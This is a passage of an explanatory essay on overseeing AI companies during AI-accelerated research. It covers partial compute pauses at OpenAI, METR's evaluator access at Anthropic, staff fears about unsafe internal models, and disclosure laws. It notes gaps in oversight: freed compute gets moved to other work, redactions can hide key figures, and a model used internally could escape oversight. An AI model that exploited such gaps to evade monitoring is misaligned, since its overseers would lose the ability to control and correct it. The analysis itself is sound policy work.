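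OpenAI also later restricted the use of one model. Use of that model fell by 59.2%, but other work absorbed about 85% of the computing power this freed. A partial pause can therefore move computing power to other work without reducing the total by much. If the restricted model had been using 100 units of compute, and its compute fell in proportion to its use, the restrictions would have freed about 59 units. Other work would have taken up about 50 of those, so total use would have fallen by only about 9 units.

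Whether such a restriction slows the loop depends on what the other work is. If the chips go to safety research or to serving customers, capability research loses both the model and the compute. If researchers carry on with the next-best model, their work may slow very little. Suppose, for example, that the restricted model makes researchers three times as productive as they would be without AI, and the older one makes them 2.5 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, switching to the older model with the same compute would slow research by about 10%.

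Restricting one model can still be worthwhile if that model is the dangerous one, because it keeps the riskiest agents away from sensitive systems, which was OpenAI's main concern after the Hugging Face attack. But a company that wants to slow AI research has to limit the total compute for capability research, not just access to one model or one kind of training. It would also have to record where the freed chips go, because otherwise neither the company nor an outsider could tell how much the pause had slowed research.

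### Outside evaluators and worried staff

Outsiders can make it harder for a company to overlook or play down crossing a threshold, but only if they see the evidence and can publish their conclusions. METR's terms at Anthropic varied a lot during the autumn of 2026.

On September 1, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. It also had ten working days to test the model itself. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR signed off.

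In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For the later assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, METR had much more evidence and full control of its conclusions, subject to the redactions.

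Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff get the employee-like access that Amodei had called for. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

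Continuous access is better than reviews of finished models for monitoring recursive self-improvement, because evaluators can see a model while it is helping to build the next one. They could also notice if a company moved its chips from a paused project to a similar one. But the access depends on voluntary agreements, and the evaluators have no power to stop a training run. Even a narrow redaction can remove the one figure readers need, such as an estimate of algorithmic progress.

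Outside review has changed what Anthropic publishes. After METR criticised the February risk report, the two organisations discussed changes. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original and described the differences. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. Publishing both versions was a good decision because readers could see what METR had thought before Anthropic responded.

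Employees are another check, since they can see problems before any evaluator does. Anthropic has to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of them, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report doesn't show how common these views are, but it suggests that the concern extends well beyond the companies' official documents.

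Axios reported that staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

Some newer laws apply to models that a company keeps for internal use. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama, Chen and Xu, 2026), a guide for people who work at AI companies, covers the main rules in California, New York, Illinois and the EU.

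California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use most directly. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company escapes oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries are not public. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

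SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which can make a voluntary promise legally binding. But Anthropic writes that it handles such legal requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so publishing the policy's threshold for accelerated research does not automatically make it enforceable.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

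The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. These duties mainly apply to models that companies place on the European market. The Act exempts research and testing before that point, and one of its recitals suggests that a model used only for internal processes can also fall outside the rules if it isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. If a company used a model only to develop its successor, most of these duties might therefore not apply until the successor went on sale.

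None of these laws requires a company to publish how fast its research is progressing, how much of the work AI does or how much compute its research agents use. A regulator in California might learn some of this from a confidential risk summary, but only if the company judged it relevant to a catastrophe. The public learned of Anthropic's November 10 determination through a share offering, and a company that was not selling shares could have made the same determination without telling anyone.
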